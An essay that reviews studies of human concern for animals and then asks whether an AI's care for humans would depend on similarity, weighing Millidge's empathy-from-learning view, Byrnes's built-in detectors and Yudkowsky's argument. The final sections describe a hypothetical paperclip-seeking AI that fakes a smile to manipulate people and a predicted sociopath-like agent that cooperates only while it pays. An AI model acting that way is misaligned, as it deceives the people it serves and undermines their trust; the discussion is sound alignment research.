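A person can favour humans in these dilemmas without being speciesist. For example, participants may not accept that the human and the animal have equal minds. They might assume that even a severely impaired human has some capacity the description left out, such as a finer moral sense.

The chimpanzee experiments controlled for this. Participants read that the human and the chimpanzee at each level had "the exact same mental capacities" and that all of them felt pain equally. They then rated those capacities from 0 to 100, and Caviola and colleagues excluded the 41 people who rated a chimpanzee's at least five points below the matching human's. The results followed the same pattern when those people were included, and also when the researchers excluded people who thought that chimpanzees suffer less.

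These checks make it unlikely that doubts about overall intelligence explain the result. They are less effective at ruling out a belief about one particular capacity, because someone can give two beings the same overall score and still think only one of them has that capacity. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, given how many capacities their text covered.

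Some philosophers argue that a cognitively impaired human matters fully because humans typically have advanced minds. Another experiment in *Humans first* tested whether people think this way, using extraterrestrial species whose typical members had either basic or advanced mental capacities. Most participants put humans first even when the other species was as advanced as humans or more advanced.

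Factors other than mental capacity are harder to exclude. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave the same dilemmas to language models. Their paper, *Speciesism in AI*, lists several reasons to save a human that don't rest on species. Humans live longer, so they may have more well-being ahead of them. They may also have dependents, civic responsibilities and a larger effect on other people's lives.

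The snowfall story specified that every person and monkey could easily survive alone, so that nobody would save one just because it was more helpless. But neither that story nor the chimpanzee dilemmas gave the human and the animal equal family ties or equal years left to live. A participant who pictured a grieving mother could reasonably save the human without thinking that humans matter more in themselves.

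*Humans first* also offers an indirect answer. Caviola and colleagues asked whom a human should save and whom a non-human should save in otherwise identical dilemmas. Many participants thought that each should save a member of its own species. Grief and lost years of life can't explain that preference, because they would be the same whoever did the rescuing. It looks more like loyalty to one's own kind, which Caviola and colleagues count as a form of speciesism, although some philosophers defend it as a duty.

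Other participants thought that even a non-human should save the human. They may believe that humans have superior value, or they may have been thinking of the human's family. Telling participants that neither being has living relatives and that both would live another ten years would help distinguish these explanations.

### Pigs and dogs

Comparing pigs with dogs removes most of these complications, because they are equally distant relatives of humans. Piazza and Loughnan write that pigs match and sometimes exceed dogs in cognitive ability. If intelligence decided how much people care about an animal, they would care at least as much about pigs as about dogs.

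Mistaken beliefs about pigs are only part of the reason people care more for dogs. In the first study by Wilks and colleagues, both children and adults thought dogs were more intelligent and more sentient than pigs, but dogs still had an advantage after the analysis accounted for those beliefs. Convincing people that pigs are clever would therefore probably narrow the gap without closing it. In Piazza and Loughnan's experiment, pigs that people accepted as intelligent scored 52.7 for moral standing, no higher than trablans described as unintelligent (54.4) and lower than tapirs described as unintelligent (62.2).

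Eating pork explains some of this, but it may not be the original cause. According to Wilks and colleagues, young children often know nothing about meat production, yet they already clearly preferred dogs to pigs. Children with regular exposure to dogs favoured humans over dogs less than other children did (−2.3 against 2.4). Living with a dog could cause this difference, or families who keep dogs may already care more about animals. But even children without regular exposure favoured humans over dogs (2.4) less than they favoured humans over pigs (6.0), so personal experience isn't necessary for the preference. Stories and other people's attitudes may be enough to produce it.

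Affection probably also matters for adults, who favoured dogs more when Caviola and Capraro asked them to think emotionally. Dogs can benefit from this affection even if they are no cleverer than pigs.

Intelligence can make people care about an animal they have never heard of, and it can lead them to favor one animal over another of the same species. It has much less effect on their concern for animals they already eat, and it doesn't give pigs the place that dogs have in people's homes. Piazza and Loughnan expect campaigns about animals' intelligence to work better when the audience doesn't take part in the harm, as when Westerners hear about Japanese whaling. Facts about pigs' intelligence are harder to act on for people who would have to give up bacon.

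## Fish, insects and octopuses as test cases

Animals that rank high on some of kinship, similarity, charisma and perceived mind but low on others can help show which of the four matters most. An octopus is a very distant relative of humans with a reputation for intelligence, while a rat is a slightly closer relative than a dog but has few admirers.

### Fish

Fish have a head, a backbone and two eyes, as people do, but they give people little to respond to. A hooked trout makes no cry that the angler can hear, and its face barely moves. In *Fish welfare in a changing world*, Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026) expect people to feel less empathy for fish than for many mammals and birds, partly because people rarely interact with fish directly and fish live in a very different environment.

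People in surveys rank fish low, though not always by much. Rey Planellas and colleagues describe three surveys from 2005 to 2010. Norwegians gave fish less of a right not to suffer than dogs, cows or chickens, and most Dutch respondents thought welfare-friendly production mattered less for fish than for pigs, but both gaps were small. The gap was larger in Finland, where just over half of the people who thought chickens could feel stress thought the same of salmon.

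Most people nevertheless believe that fish feel pain. In a survey of 9,197 adults in nine EU countries, reported in Compassion in World Farming's *Public attitudes towards aquatic animal welfare* (2024), 71% thought fish feel pain, 51% thought they are intelligent, and 45% thought they feel positive emotions such as pleasure. People's tendency to agree with survey statements can't have inflated the pain figure, because the statement they were given was that fish do *not* feel pain, and these respondents disagreed.

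In the same survey, 91% said that fish welfare deserves at least as much protection as the welfare of other animals people eat. That is much more concern than the rankings suggest, but campaign groups commissioned the survey, and respondents didn't have to give up anything to answer this way.

In *Perception of Fish Sentience, Welfare and Humane Slaughter by Highly Educated Citizens*, a survey of 782 people in two South American cities, an even smaller share of respondents thought that fish feel no pain, at 2.3% in Bogotá and 5.4% in Curitiba. But how much suffering they saw depended on the setting. Over 70% chose the highest level for fish caught with a hook and line, compared with about 36% for farmed fish and 12% for pet fish.

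A belief that fish can't suffer is therefore not the main reason people neglect them. People also kill fish in enormous numbers. In *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, Mood and Brooke (2024) estimated that people caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. They divided the recorded tonnage of each species by its estimated average weight. The total catch averaged 77 million tonnes a year, so the average fish weighed only 35 to 70 grams. About 28% of the fish were anchoveta, a small Peruvian anchovy.

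In 2019 the catch was lower, at 980 billion to 1.9 trillion fish, but wild fish still made up 87.5% of the vertebrates that people killed for food or feed. These figures leave out illegal catches, fish that crews throw back, and fish that die in lost nets. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which compiles the statistics, reports wild-caught crocodiles and marine mammals by number but fish only by weight. Anchovies are easier to weigh than to count, but their total weight doesn't show how many died.

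### Insects: indifference and disgust

A low score for liking or empathy could mean that people feel nothing for an animal and will probably ignore it, or that they find it disgusting and may kill it.

Frynta, Janovcová and colleagues (2021), in *Emotions triggered by live arthropods shed light on spider phobia*, separated these reactions. Arthropods are animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton, such as insects, spiders and crabs. The researchers put live specimens of 62 species in transparent boxes, and 329 adults rated each for fear, disgust and beauty from 1 (none) to 7. These are some of the averages, adjusted for body size:

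| | Fear | Disgust | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpions | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Spiders | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Centipedes and millipedes | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Cockroaches | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Beetles | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Crabs | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

These arthropods are all equally related to humans, so evolutionary distance can't explain why people react to them differently. Beetles and crabs caused hardly any fear or disgust, and people found them rather beautiful. Cockroaches caused some disgust but little fear. Larger species scored higher for fear, disgust and beauty, so size doesn't simply make an arthropod more likable.

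Species that people found more disgusting tended to seem less beautiful to them (a correlation of −.44), but fear and beauty were almost unrelated (.06). People apparently find it easier to see beauty in an animal that frightens them than in one that disgusts them.

The study left out flying insects and avoided anything under three centimetres long, which excludes most of the insects people meet. Its beetles did much better than the one in Batt's line drawings, perhaps because a large live beetle has colours and a shine that a drawing lacks.

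Fear of scorpions makes sense, since they kill about 2,600 people a year. Frynta and colleagues suggest that people's fear of spiders, most of which are harmless, may be an extension of it. Cockroaches rarely hurt anybody, so disgust at them needs a different explanation. Fukano and Soga (2021), in *Why do so many modern people hate insects?*, treat disgust as an adaptation for avoiding infection. Fleeing a harmless insect costs little, while touching an infectious one can cost a lot. If *p* is the chance that an insect carries disease, *C* the cost of catching it and *c* the cost of avoiding the insect needlessly, avoidance pays when

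*pC* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If infection is 99 times as harmful as needless avoidance, avoiding the insect is the better choice whenever the chance of infection, *p*, is above 1%. On this reasoning, someone who can't tell a ladybird from a cockroach is better off avoiding both.

Fukano and Soga tested their theory on 13,000 people across Japan. *Modern people's hatred of bugs is "caused by urbanization"* (2021), an article from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), reports that some people saw images of insects against an outdoor background and others saw the same insects against an indoor one. People found the insects more disgusting indoors, where they would be closer to food and beds. The exception was the rhinoceros beetle, which Japanese people often keep as a pet.

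People who were good at identifying insects felt disgust at cockroaches but less at ladybirds, while people who were bad at it tended to dislike both strongly. This part of the study was only correlational, so it may be that people who hate insects avoid learning their names.

Parasites provoke particularly strong disgust. *A multivariate analysis of women's mating strategies and sexual selection* mentions an earlier experiment in which women found photographs of ticks and lice 3.3 standard deviations more disgusting than control images. This may explain the tick's low compassion score. Lymbery and Smit write that parasites may make up half of all living species, but that even a global plan to conserve them excludes any that might endanger human health or livelihoods.

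*Edible Insects as Food* reports that psychologists have linked disgust to moral exclusion, which might be why people struggle to empathise with insects. The evidence that disgust changes behaviour is weaker. *Does Insect Aversion Lead to Increased Household Pesticide Use?* found that aversion had no significant effect on how much pesticide people used at home.

Some people also worry about insects' welfare. *Cutting-edge exploration of insect utilization in ruminant nutrition* describes a survey of 361 American adults about feeding insects to livestock. Among those who supported the idea or were neutral, 26% named insect welfare as a concern, almost as many as named livestock welfare (29%). The sample wasn't representative, but the result suggests that people aren't completely indifferent to insects.

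### Octopuses

Octopuses are molluscs, like slugs and scallops, and are no more closely related to humans than insects are. Ragusa writes that octopuses attract more moral concern than their kinship to humans predicts, but he gives no figures for how much more.

Octopuses are more popular than relatives such as slugs. In a small study, *Testing the snake-detection hypothesis*, people rated slugs as more disgusting than snakes. Octopuses are also soft and slimy, so something else must make up for that texture. The obvious candidates are their eyes, media coverage and intelligence.

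Having eyes is probably not enough to make people care about an animal. Octopuses and many fish have two large eyes that look somewhat like ours, but people care less about the fish. Scallops have dozens of eyes along the edge of the shell, and raters in the survey by Miralles and colleagues said they understood scallops very little.

Media coverage is a better-supported explanation for concern about octopuses. Mather (2023), in *Ethics and Invertebrates*, credits *My Octopus Teacher*, an Oscar-winning documentary about a diver and a wild octopus, with greatly expanding public sympathy. However, she cites no survey comparing attitudes before and after the film. The film also can't explain all the concern, because the EU directive that protects octopuses in research dates from 2010, a decade before the film came out.

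The film showed an octopus behaving cleverly, so it is hard to tell whether the coverage or the animal's intelligence made viewers care. The best evidence that intelligence matters is indirect. Piazza and Loughnan found that people were more concerned about an invented animal when it was described as intelligent, and most Britons and Americans know about as little about octopuses as they do about an invented animal, and rarely eat them. If intelligence is the reason, octopus films should raise less concern for octopuses in Spain or Japan, where many people eat them. Another test would be to show some viewers an octopus opening a jar and others the same octopus changing colour, then compare their concern.

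Intelligence doesn't help every invertebrate's case equally. Mather points out that bees can learn from one another, but says the scientific case for consciousness has been less well received for insects than for octopuses.

### Bees, rats and bats

Bees are useful to people, but none of the four notions covers usefulness. The socio-zoological scale, which Rey Planellas and colleagues attribute to Arluke and Sanders, does include it. The scale ranks animals by their importance to people, and also takes account of how cuddly, harmful or "demonic" people consider them.

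Usefulness hasn't made bees popular in every survey. Batt's students liked the bee no more than the beetle. Ragusa says that some people fear bees and others are fascinated by them. He also says that teaching people about bees' role in food production reliably raises concern for them, but he gives no effect sizes. A grower could also want bees to pollinate crops without caring how individual bees fare.

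Rats and bats have fur, four limbs and typical mammalian faces, yet many people dislike them. In an American study that Mather describes, the four least-liked animals were the cockroach, the mosquito, the wasp and the rat. Ragusa attributes dislike of rats and bats to their nocturnal or scavenging habits and to stories that portray them as dirty or sinister.

*Edible Insects in Slavic Culture* describes research in which phobias of predators such as lions and sharks came from fear, while phobias of rats, spiders and bugs came mainly from disgust. Disgust seems to reduce concern more than fear does, which fits the kinship survey, where the great white shark's compassion score was higher than expected and the tick's was lower.

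### How the four notions perform

The table compares each notion's predictions with the findings of studies. The predictions for similarity and charisma are rough judgements based on the animals' bodies and fame. "No data" means none of the studies described here measured it.

| | Kinship | Similarity | Charisma | Perceived mind | Observed concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Middling | Low | Low, except sharks | Middling | Below farm mammals and birds, but substantial |
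| Cockroaches | Low | Low | Low | No data | Disgust |
| Bees | Low | Low | Middling | No data | Mixed |
| Octopuses | Low | Low, except eyes | Middling | High | Reportedly high; no figures |
| Rats | High | High | Low | No data | Among the least liked |
| Bats | High | Fairly high | Low | No data | Reportedly low; no figures |

Kinship is the worst predictor of how much people care about these animals, because it is wrong about octopuses, rats and bats. Similarity is wrong about the same animals. Perceived mind predicts well for octopuses and fairly well for fish, but without data on how clever people think rats and bats are, it can't be tested on the hardest cases. Charisma fits most of the animals, though partly because calling an animal charismatic is close to saying that people like it.

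An animal that is remote, unlike us, plain and apparently stupid should leave people indifferent, as most beetles seem to, but none of these four traits predicts disgust. To explain why cockroaches, ticks and rats disgust people, we also need to know whether an animal seems likely to contaminate people or their food.

### Sentience and the law

Fish rank lower in people's concern than the evidence of their sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain, would suggest. They have nerve endings that respond to pressure, heat and harmful chemicals much as those of mammals do. After an injection of acid they may breathe faster and stop feeding, and painkillers reduce these changes, more so at higher doses. Fish also learn to fear a light or sound that predicts an electric shock.

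Sceptics answer that fish lack a mammalian cortex, which they consider necessary for conscious pain. Rey Planellas and colleagues reply that the fish forebrain has a corresponding region, but they acknowledge that researchers have repeated few of the pain studies in other species. The team's 17 members range from strong sceptics to people who fully accept that fish feel pain.

The evidence for pain in decapods, the group that includes crabs and lobsters, comes partly from experiments on shelters. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews studies in which crustaceans received shocks inside the dark shelters where they normally hide. Many left and later avoided the shelter. They were less likely to leave when they seemed to have more to lose by leaving, and the change in behavior lasted long after the shock, so a reflex alone can't explain their response. *A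 History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* stresses that results like these are consistent with pain but can't prove it, in crustaceans or any other animal.

British law now recognises decapods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, as sentient. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* reports that they came under the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 after a review of more than 300 studies, although scientists still disagree about the evidence. Mather notes that only a few countries, not including the United States, protect invertebrates in research, and that these laws cover almost only cephalopods.

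Fish have wider legal recognition, but often few detailed rules to protect them. EU law recognizes them as sentient, yet Rey Planellas and colleagues question how far it protects farmed fish. Britain gives fish basic protection but excludes farmed fish from its more detailed welfare rules. Doubts about whether fish feel pain can also weaken their protection in practice. *But It's Just a Fish* describes a case in which British researchers received permission to withhold painkillers from fish after invasive surgery, partly because of published arguments that fish are unlikely to feel pain emotionally.

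Insects have the least protection. *Entomology beyond research and education* says that they meet many of the key criteria for sentience, but that the laws protecting vertebrates in research don't cover them. Klobučar and Fisher (2023) point out in *When Do We Start Caring About Insect Welfare?* that welfare law typically doesn't cover farmed insects either. *Honeybee Sentience* calls the evidence for sentience in bees inconclusive, but proposes that the EU's research directive cover them as a precaution.

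Public concern doesn't follow the evidence closely either. In the EU survey by Compassion in World Farming, 61% of respondents wanted to ban the sale of live lobsters to consumers, the same share as for fish, and 48% wanted such a ban for mussels, which have no head and no central brain. Some people may object to selling any animal alive. Others may not need evidence of pain to be concerned. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* discusses one such view, the Jain principle of non-violence towards all living beings.

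### Whether information changes attitudes

The clearest figure for the effect of information comes from a study of German consumers described by Rey Planellas and colleagues. Telling consumers what an organic label meant for the animals' welfare raised the extra amount they would pay for organic trout by €2.40 a kilogram. The effect is substantial, but it concerns willingness to pay after reading the information, and Rey Planellas and colleagues don't say whether it lasted.

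Contact with animals can also change people's attitudes toward them. Mather describes trainee teachers who became more positive about Madagascar cockroaches after spending time with them, but not about other species. *Edible Insects as Food* describes a class in which students who trained chickens to perform tasks came to like them more and consider them more intelligent. Nobody seems to have tried this with insects, although bees would be good candidates because they learn quickly.

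Ragusa claims that learning about an animal's intelligence, social life or ecological role can change people's responses within a single session, but such a quick change may also fade quickly. Mather reports a longer-lasting effect in German schoolchildren who visited an outdoor "green classroom". When they later drew what lived there, they included more of the soil and its inhabitants. The visits made the children notice invertebrates more, but the drawings don't show whether they cared what happened to the animals.

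## Would an artificial mind's care depend on similarity?

The argument that a superintelligence might care for humans only if they seemed near or appealing enough has four premises:

1. People's care for other species depends on how near or appealing those species are.
2. An AI's care for other beings would arise by a similar mechanism.
3. Humans would be near or appealing by the AI's own measure.
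4. An AI that found humans near or appealing would treat them well.

The animal evidence only roughly supports the claim that people care more for animals similar to themselves, since rats are slightly closer relatives of ours than dogs are but much less popular. Even a perfect pattern among people would be relevant to machines only if people and machines came to care in similar ways. If care is a side effect of how any mind learns, an AI would probably have it too, but if it comes from circuits that evolved in animals, an AI would have it only if somebody built it in.

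### Empathy as a side effect of learning

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy comes from learning itself, though he calls the argument "pretty speculative". He reasons that every learning animal gets only a few basic rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but can meet or imagine an enormous number of situations. It can't try them all, so it learns a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a situation is, even one it has never met.

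The reward model takes its input from the animal's world model, an internal summary of what is going on. The world model represents each situation as a long list of numbers, and two situations are close together when their numbers are similar. A good world model also reuses its concepts. Millidge estimates that learning every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would take at least twice the storage and data. Being in pain and watching a similar creature in pain should therefore give the reward model similar inputs. The reward model has learned that the animal's own pain is bad, so it predicts that the other creature's pain is bad too.

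This prediction is a mistake, because the other creature's pain doesn't hurt the observer. But an animal that makes this mistake will try to prevent the other's pain, even if all its basic rewards are selfish.

Millidge expects two predictors in the brain to make this mistake. One, the reward model, produces the wish to help. The other, centred on the amygdala, anticipates pain and triggers reflexes, which would explain why people wince when someone else gets hurt. He believes that working out what another creature thinks is a separate ability, which any good world model will develop and which doesn't involve care.

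If he is right, empathy should be common among mammals and should weaken gradually toward less similar creatures. He points out that rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat get shocked, and will give up food to spare another rat a shock. He also cites the finding that people's empathy for a species declines with its evolutionary distance from humans.

That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the empathy scores of Miralles and colleagues reflect how well people said they understood the animals, which is closer to the ability Millidge separates from caring. The study's compassion scores are more relevant, and they fell less steeply.

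Millidge doesn't claim that every AI would develop empathy this way. An AI with an exact rule for scoring any situation would have no need to learn a reward model, so nothing could spill over. His earlier post, *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), describes such a program, which lists its possible plans, simulates each one, scores the results and carries out the best plan. But designers rarely have a rule that can score everything an agent might imagine, so he expects advanced AIs to learn their reward models, as mammals do.

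### A toy reward model

A very small example shows both how this spillover could happen and how it could disappear. Suppose an agent's world model describes each situation with two numbers. "Pain" is 1 if somebody is in pain, and "self" is 1 if the situation is happening to the agent. The reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

value = *a* × pain + *b* × self

At first the agent learns only from its own experience. Its own pain (pain 1, self 1) brings a reward of −1, and its own comfort (pain 0, self 1) brings 0. The comfort case requires *b* = 0, so the pain case requires *a* = −1. When the agent sees another being in pain (pain 1, self 0), the model predicts −1, the same as for the agent's own pain. If the other being is so different that its suffering activates the pain feature at only 0.2, the model predicts −0.2. The agent therefore cares less about beings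 that are less like it, although nobody programmed it to care about anyone.

Now suppose the agent watches a fully similar being in pain and loses nothing. This adds a third case, with pain 1, self 0 and a reward of 0. No pair of weights fits all three cases, so the agent uses the pair that minimises the sum of the squared errors:

(*a* + *b* + 1)² + *b*² + *a*²

The minimum is at *a* = *b* = −1/3, so the predicted value of the other being's pain shrinks from −1 to −1/3. After *n* such cases it is −1/(2*n* + 1), or about −0.05 after ten.

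This compromise also makes the agent's predictions about itself inaccurate. After ten cases it rates its own pain at −0.52, almost the same as its own comfort at −0.48. A third feature that equals 1 only when pain and self occur together would greatly improve these predictions. With a weight of −1 on this feature and 0 on the other two, the model fits every case exactly and gives another being's pain a value of 0.

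| What the agent has learned from | Value of a similar being's pain | Value of a very different being's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pain and comfort | −1 | −0.2 |
| The same, plus one case of a similar being's pain that cost it nothing | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| The same, plus ten such cases | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| The same cases, with a feature for "pain and self together" | 0 | 0 |

The example also weakens Millidge's point about efficiency. The agent can stop caring about others without making a second copy of all its concepts. It can keep one shared concept of pain and add a feature that marks whose pain it is. It needs such features only for the few things that bring it reward.

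### Tofu and feta

Byrnes (2024) makes essentially this objection to Millidge in *Against empathy-by-default*. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody likes feta merely because they like tofu. The two taste different, so people learn separate feelings about them. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat tofu are also alike in some ways, but only eating it fills your stomach. An agent has to distinguish the two anyway to predict what will happen next, so its reward model can use the same distinction.

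Byrnes accepts that liking one thing can briefly spill over to similar things. A child who loves tofu and has never seen feta may like the look of feta until they taste it. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that thinking about a friend's happiness and being happy yourself will always use some of the same neurons. But he thinks this overlap can't sustain a wish to help, because the reward model soon learns that the friend's happiness brings no reward.

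A commenter on Millidge's post makes the same point using chocolate as an example. If seeing someone else eat chocolate makes you expect a reward that never comes, your brain should learn to stop expecting it. Millidge replied that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where they don't, the brain may respond to the spillover with a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy.

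He also agreed with commenters that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect. This is a big concession, because a superintelligence would presumably be the product of very strong optimisation. He sees the effect as a starting point that designers could strengthen, not as a complete way to make AI safe.

The objection is less decisive for an AI that stops learning. Byrnes is describing an agent that keeps updating what it wants throughout its life, as he believes people do. If developers freeze an AI's reward model before it has seen many cases of others' pain, any spillover it has then will remain.

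Care might also survive if other beings' pain usually does leave the agent worse off. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that this is true of very social animals, especially when they are young and depend on others. Byrnes answered that such care should end when it stops benefiting the agent, just as children who learn not to drive cars start driving without a second thought when they are old enough.

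Wincing is harder for Byrnes to explain, because adults still flinch when they see someone get punched. He answers that needless flinching does little harm. If a flash in the corner of your eye means a punch only 2% of the time, tensing your stomach every time is still worthwhile, so the brain gains little by correcting the false alarms. Changing your plans to help a stranger is a much bigger sacrifice, so the brain should correct that error sooner.

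### Built-in detectors

If spillover fades so quickly, something else must explain why adults care about each other. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes an evolved circuit. In his account, the brainstem contains crude detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. When one fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, and its model of feelings comes to represent how the other person seems to feel. A predictor that has learned from the observer's own feelings then signals pleasure or distress. The circuit turns that signal into a real reward or punishment, so that a friend's suffering feels bad and an enemy's feels good. The response is stronger when the other person seems important.

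In Byrnes's account, the predictor learns only while people attend to their own bodies, so it never receives the correction that eliminated the toy agent's concern. He says he is less confident about the later steps than about the detectors, and calls the particular circuits speculative.

This proposal is closer to Millidge's than the dispute suggests, because both involve a predictor that learns from one's own feelings and then responds to other people's. Byrnes and Millidge disagree about whether learning alone produces lasting care or whether it also takes machinery that evolved to preserve it. In the toy model, Byrnes's circuit would replace the reward of 0 for another's pain with a negative one, perhaps −0.3, so more experience would teach the agent to care instead of teaching it not to.

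Resemblance can still matter in Byrnes's account, but only if it triggers the reward itself. *Social drives 1* (2025) illustrates this with a spider. Seeing a big spider is instinctively unpleasant, and knowing that one is nearby but out of sight resembles seeing it. If this resemblance affected only what people predict, they could close their eyes, feel better, and soon learn that unseen spiders are nothing to worry about. For the fear to last, the thought of the spider must itself trigger the unpleasant signal.

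Sympathy works the same way in this account. A teddy bear can trigger it even though the bear feels nothing. A person in great distress might not trigger it if the observer looks at their deformities instead of their face, or thinks of them as a kind of machine.

Byrnes also doubts that people love elephants because elephants resemble humans. He has what he calls a vague guess that people respond to elephants' cute faces and the way they move. He adds that dogs can be friendly to both humans and goats, though neither looks, sounds or smells much like a dog. The brain's detectors for cues such as faces may be very simple. From the research he has read, Byrnes concludes that the human brainstem's face detector mostly responds to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle.

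An AI's designers could choose its detectors. Byrnes thinks it would be straightforward to make an AI find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting by connecting an ordinary image classifier to its rewards. An AI could then care about humans without having anything in common with them, as long as it recognised them correctly. He worries that an AI could fail to recognise humans, but also that it could feel compassion for microbes or teddy bears, which would be a serious problem too.

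Without such machinery, he doesn't expect an AI to care about people at all. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he discusses a plan to build AI through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. He predicts the plan would produce something like a human sociopath, which would cooperate with people only while doing so served its interests.

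### Understanding without caring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, disputes Millidge and Byrnes's shared assumption that a mind will use some of the same concepts for itself and for others. In *Sympathetic Minds*, he argues that humans need to do this but that an AI might not.

He reasons that a brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch. People can predict each other only because they have similar brains, and each can put their own brain into a state like the other person's. Once this ability had evolved, only a small further change was needed for people to feel pain when somebody else does. Natural selection favoured that change because it made people help their children, relatives and allies.

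An AI could instead model a human mind separately, perhaps with quite different algorithms, and keep the results apart from its own state. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips but needs people's cooperation. It would predict their reactions and might even display a smile to win them over, but it would see them as machines with buttons to press.

Whether a real AI would keep humans so separate depends on how it works. Yudkowsky had in mind a program that can easily move its computing resources from one task to another. Millidge argues that a neural network that learns by prediction is more likely to reuse its concepts. But he agrees that an AI could understand people perfectly without caring about them, and gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected reward.

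Two sets of simulations illustrate the difference between knowing about another's need and caring about it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, based their setup on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner that couldn't get any itself. The agent was rewarded for reducing its "drive", the distance between its energy and a healthy level. In some versions, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own.

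Agents with only their own drive rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the partner's energy level. Agents whose drive included the partner's learned to share, and both simulated animals stayed alive much longer. Sharing agents that couldn't see the partner's energy level passed food too often, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner needed it. Understanding another's needs evidently makes help more efficient, but on its own it didn't lead these agents to help.

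*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) found the same thing in a much simpler agent with a fixed, hand-written design. The agent gave its food away once the weight on its partner's distress exceeded about 0.91. Sharing lowered its final energy from 0.79 to 0.54 and raised the partner's from 0.19 to 0.44. The agent stopped helping when it was given false information about the partner's energy. In a longer task where the agent had to fetch the food first, a weight of 0.25 was enough when staying alive used little energy, but no tested weight rescued the partner when staying alive used a lot.

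Neither set of simulations refutes Millidge. Sanyal points out that without the added weight, information about the partner could not influence his agent's choices, so the result follows from the design. The agents that Yoshida and Man built did learn to predict rewards, but they received their own energy and their partner's as separate inputs, so they began with the separation between self and other that Millidge thinks most learners would not develop.

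Yoshida and Man also ran a version in which the agent had to infer its partner's energy from the partner's outward expression. The agent first learned to infer its own energy from its expression, then applied the same method to the partner. This worked because the researchers had given both agents the same way of expressing themselves. An agent with a different body would presumably misread its partner. The researchers set how much the agent cared about its partner, so in this setup similarity affected only how well it could read the partner.

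### What the animal evidence favours

Spillover explains some of the evidence on animals well. It predicts a gradual decline in concern, and it depends on how people represent an animal, not on kinship. It therefore predicts that people will feel little for a sea squirt, even though sea squirts are more closely related to humans than octopuses are.

The toy model does less well at explaining why people prefer some animals to others that are equally related to humans, such as owls to emus. It also can't explain disgust. The model's agent gives almost no weight to a very different being's pain but has no desire to harm that being, whereas many people want to kill ticks and cockroaches.

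Millidge allows that a second process can suppress empathy. He describes a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Both groups at first responded to the pain of either side, but a moment later they responded less to the other side's pain and more to their own side's. Something similar might happen when people see a rat. If so, the second process would explain much of why people care less about rats, and an AI would need that process too before its concern looked like ours.

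Built-in detectors explain these cases more easily. They fit the experiments in which children found people, dogs and cats cuter when their faces were rounder and their eyes larger. They can also explain dislike, since a detector for the way spiders scuttle can trigger fear as easily as one for faces triggers affection.

This view has more trouble explaining the effects of beliefs. People cared more about trablans, the imaginary aliens, when a text called them intelligent, although there was no face or movement to detect. Writing about how animals resemble humans also made students feel obliged to care about more animals. Byrnes can reply that thoughts trigger the detectors' signals too, as they do with the unseen spider. But if thinking that an animal is like a person is enough to trigger sympathy, then similarity does matter, and the theory becomes harder to test.

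Changes during childhood don't clearly favour either theory. Byrnes expects spillover to disappear very early in life, so he needs another explanation for why empathy rises more steeply with kinship as children grow from age five to adulthood. Millidge could say that older children distinguish more finely between themselves and other creatures. But this finer distinction should also reduce their concern for others overall, and a forced choice between two animals can't show whether it does.

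Yudkowsky's essay fits the evidence that people can accept that pigs are intelligent and still eat them, though it contains no prediction about which animals people prefer. In humans, however, understanding and caring are at least partly connected. People who scored higher on understanding animals' feelings also felt obliged to care about more animals, as we would expect if one ability evolved by building on the other.

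The animal evidence can't show whether an AI would be like us, because every person in these studies has both a learning brain and evolved instincts. Overall, the evidence best fits a mixture of detectors and spillover, though it fits detectors alone somewhat better than spillover alone. If human care can't last without those instincts, an AI that learned the way people do but lacked the instincts would probably stop caring.

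### What would decide between them

Computer simulations could distinguish between the two explanations, because researchers can build agents that learn but have no social instincts. They could reward such an agent only for its own comfort and place it among others whose bodies range from identical to very different. The agent would need to perceive itself and the others through the same sensory inputs. Throughout training, the researchers would record how negatively its reward model scores the others' pain and whether the agent would give anything up to prevent that pain.

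Millidge's account predicts that an agent will care less about others the less they resemble it, and that this concern will last at least until training strongly discourages it. It also predicts that some units in the network will respond to an action no matter who performs it, like mirror neurons in monkeys. Byrnes's account predicts that the concern will appear briefly and then vanish, even if those units remain. If the concern vanished in agents that kept learning but survived in agents with frozen reward models, both accounts would be partly right.

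The size of the agents would also matter. Millidge suggests that more powerful models may empathise more widely, which would help humans, but may also make finer distinctions, which would narrow their empathy. The toy model suggests that the second effect would be stronger, unless the agent's rewards gave it a reason to care.

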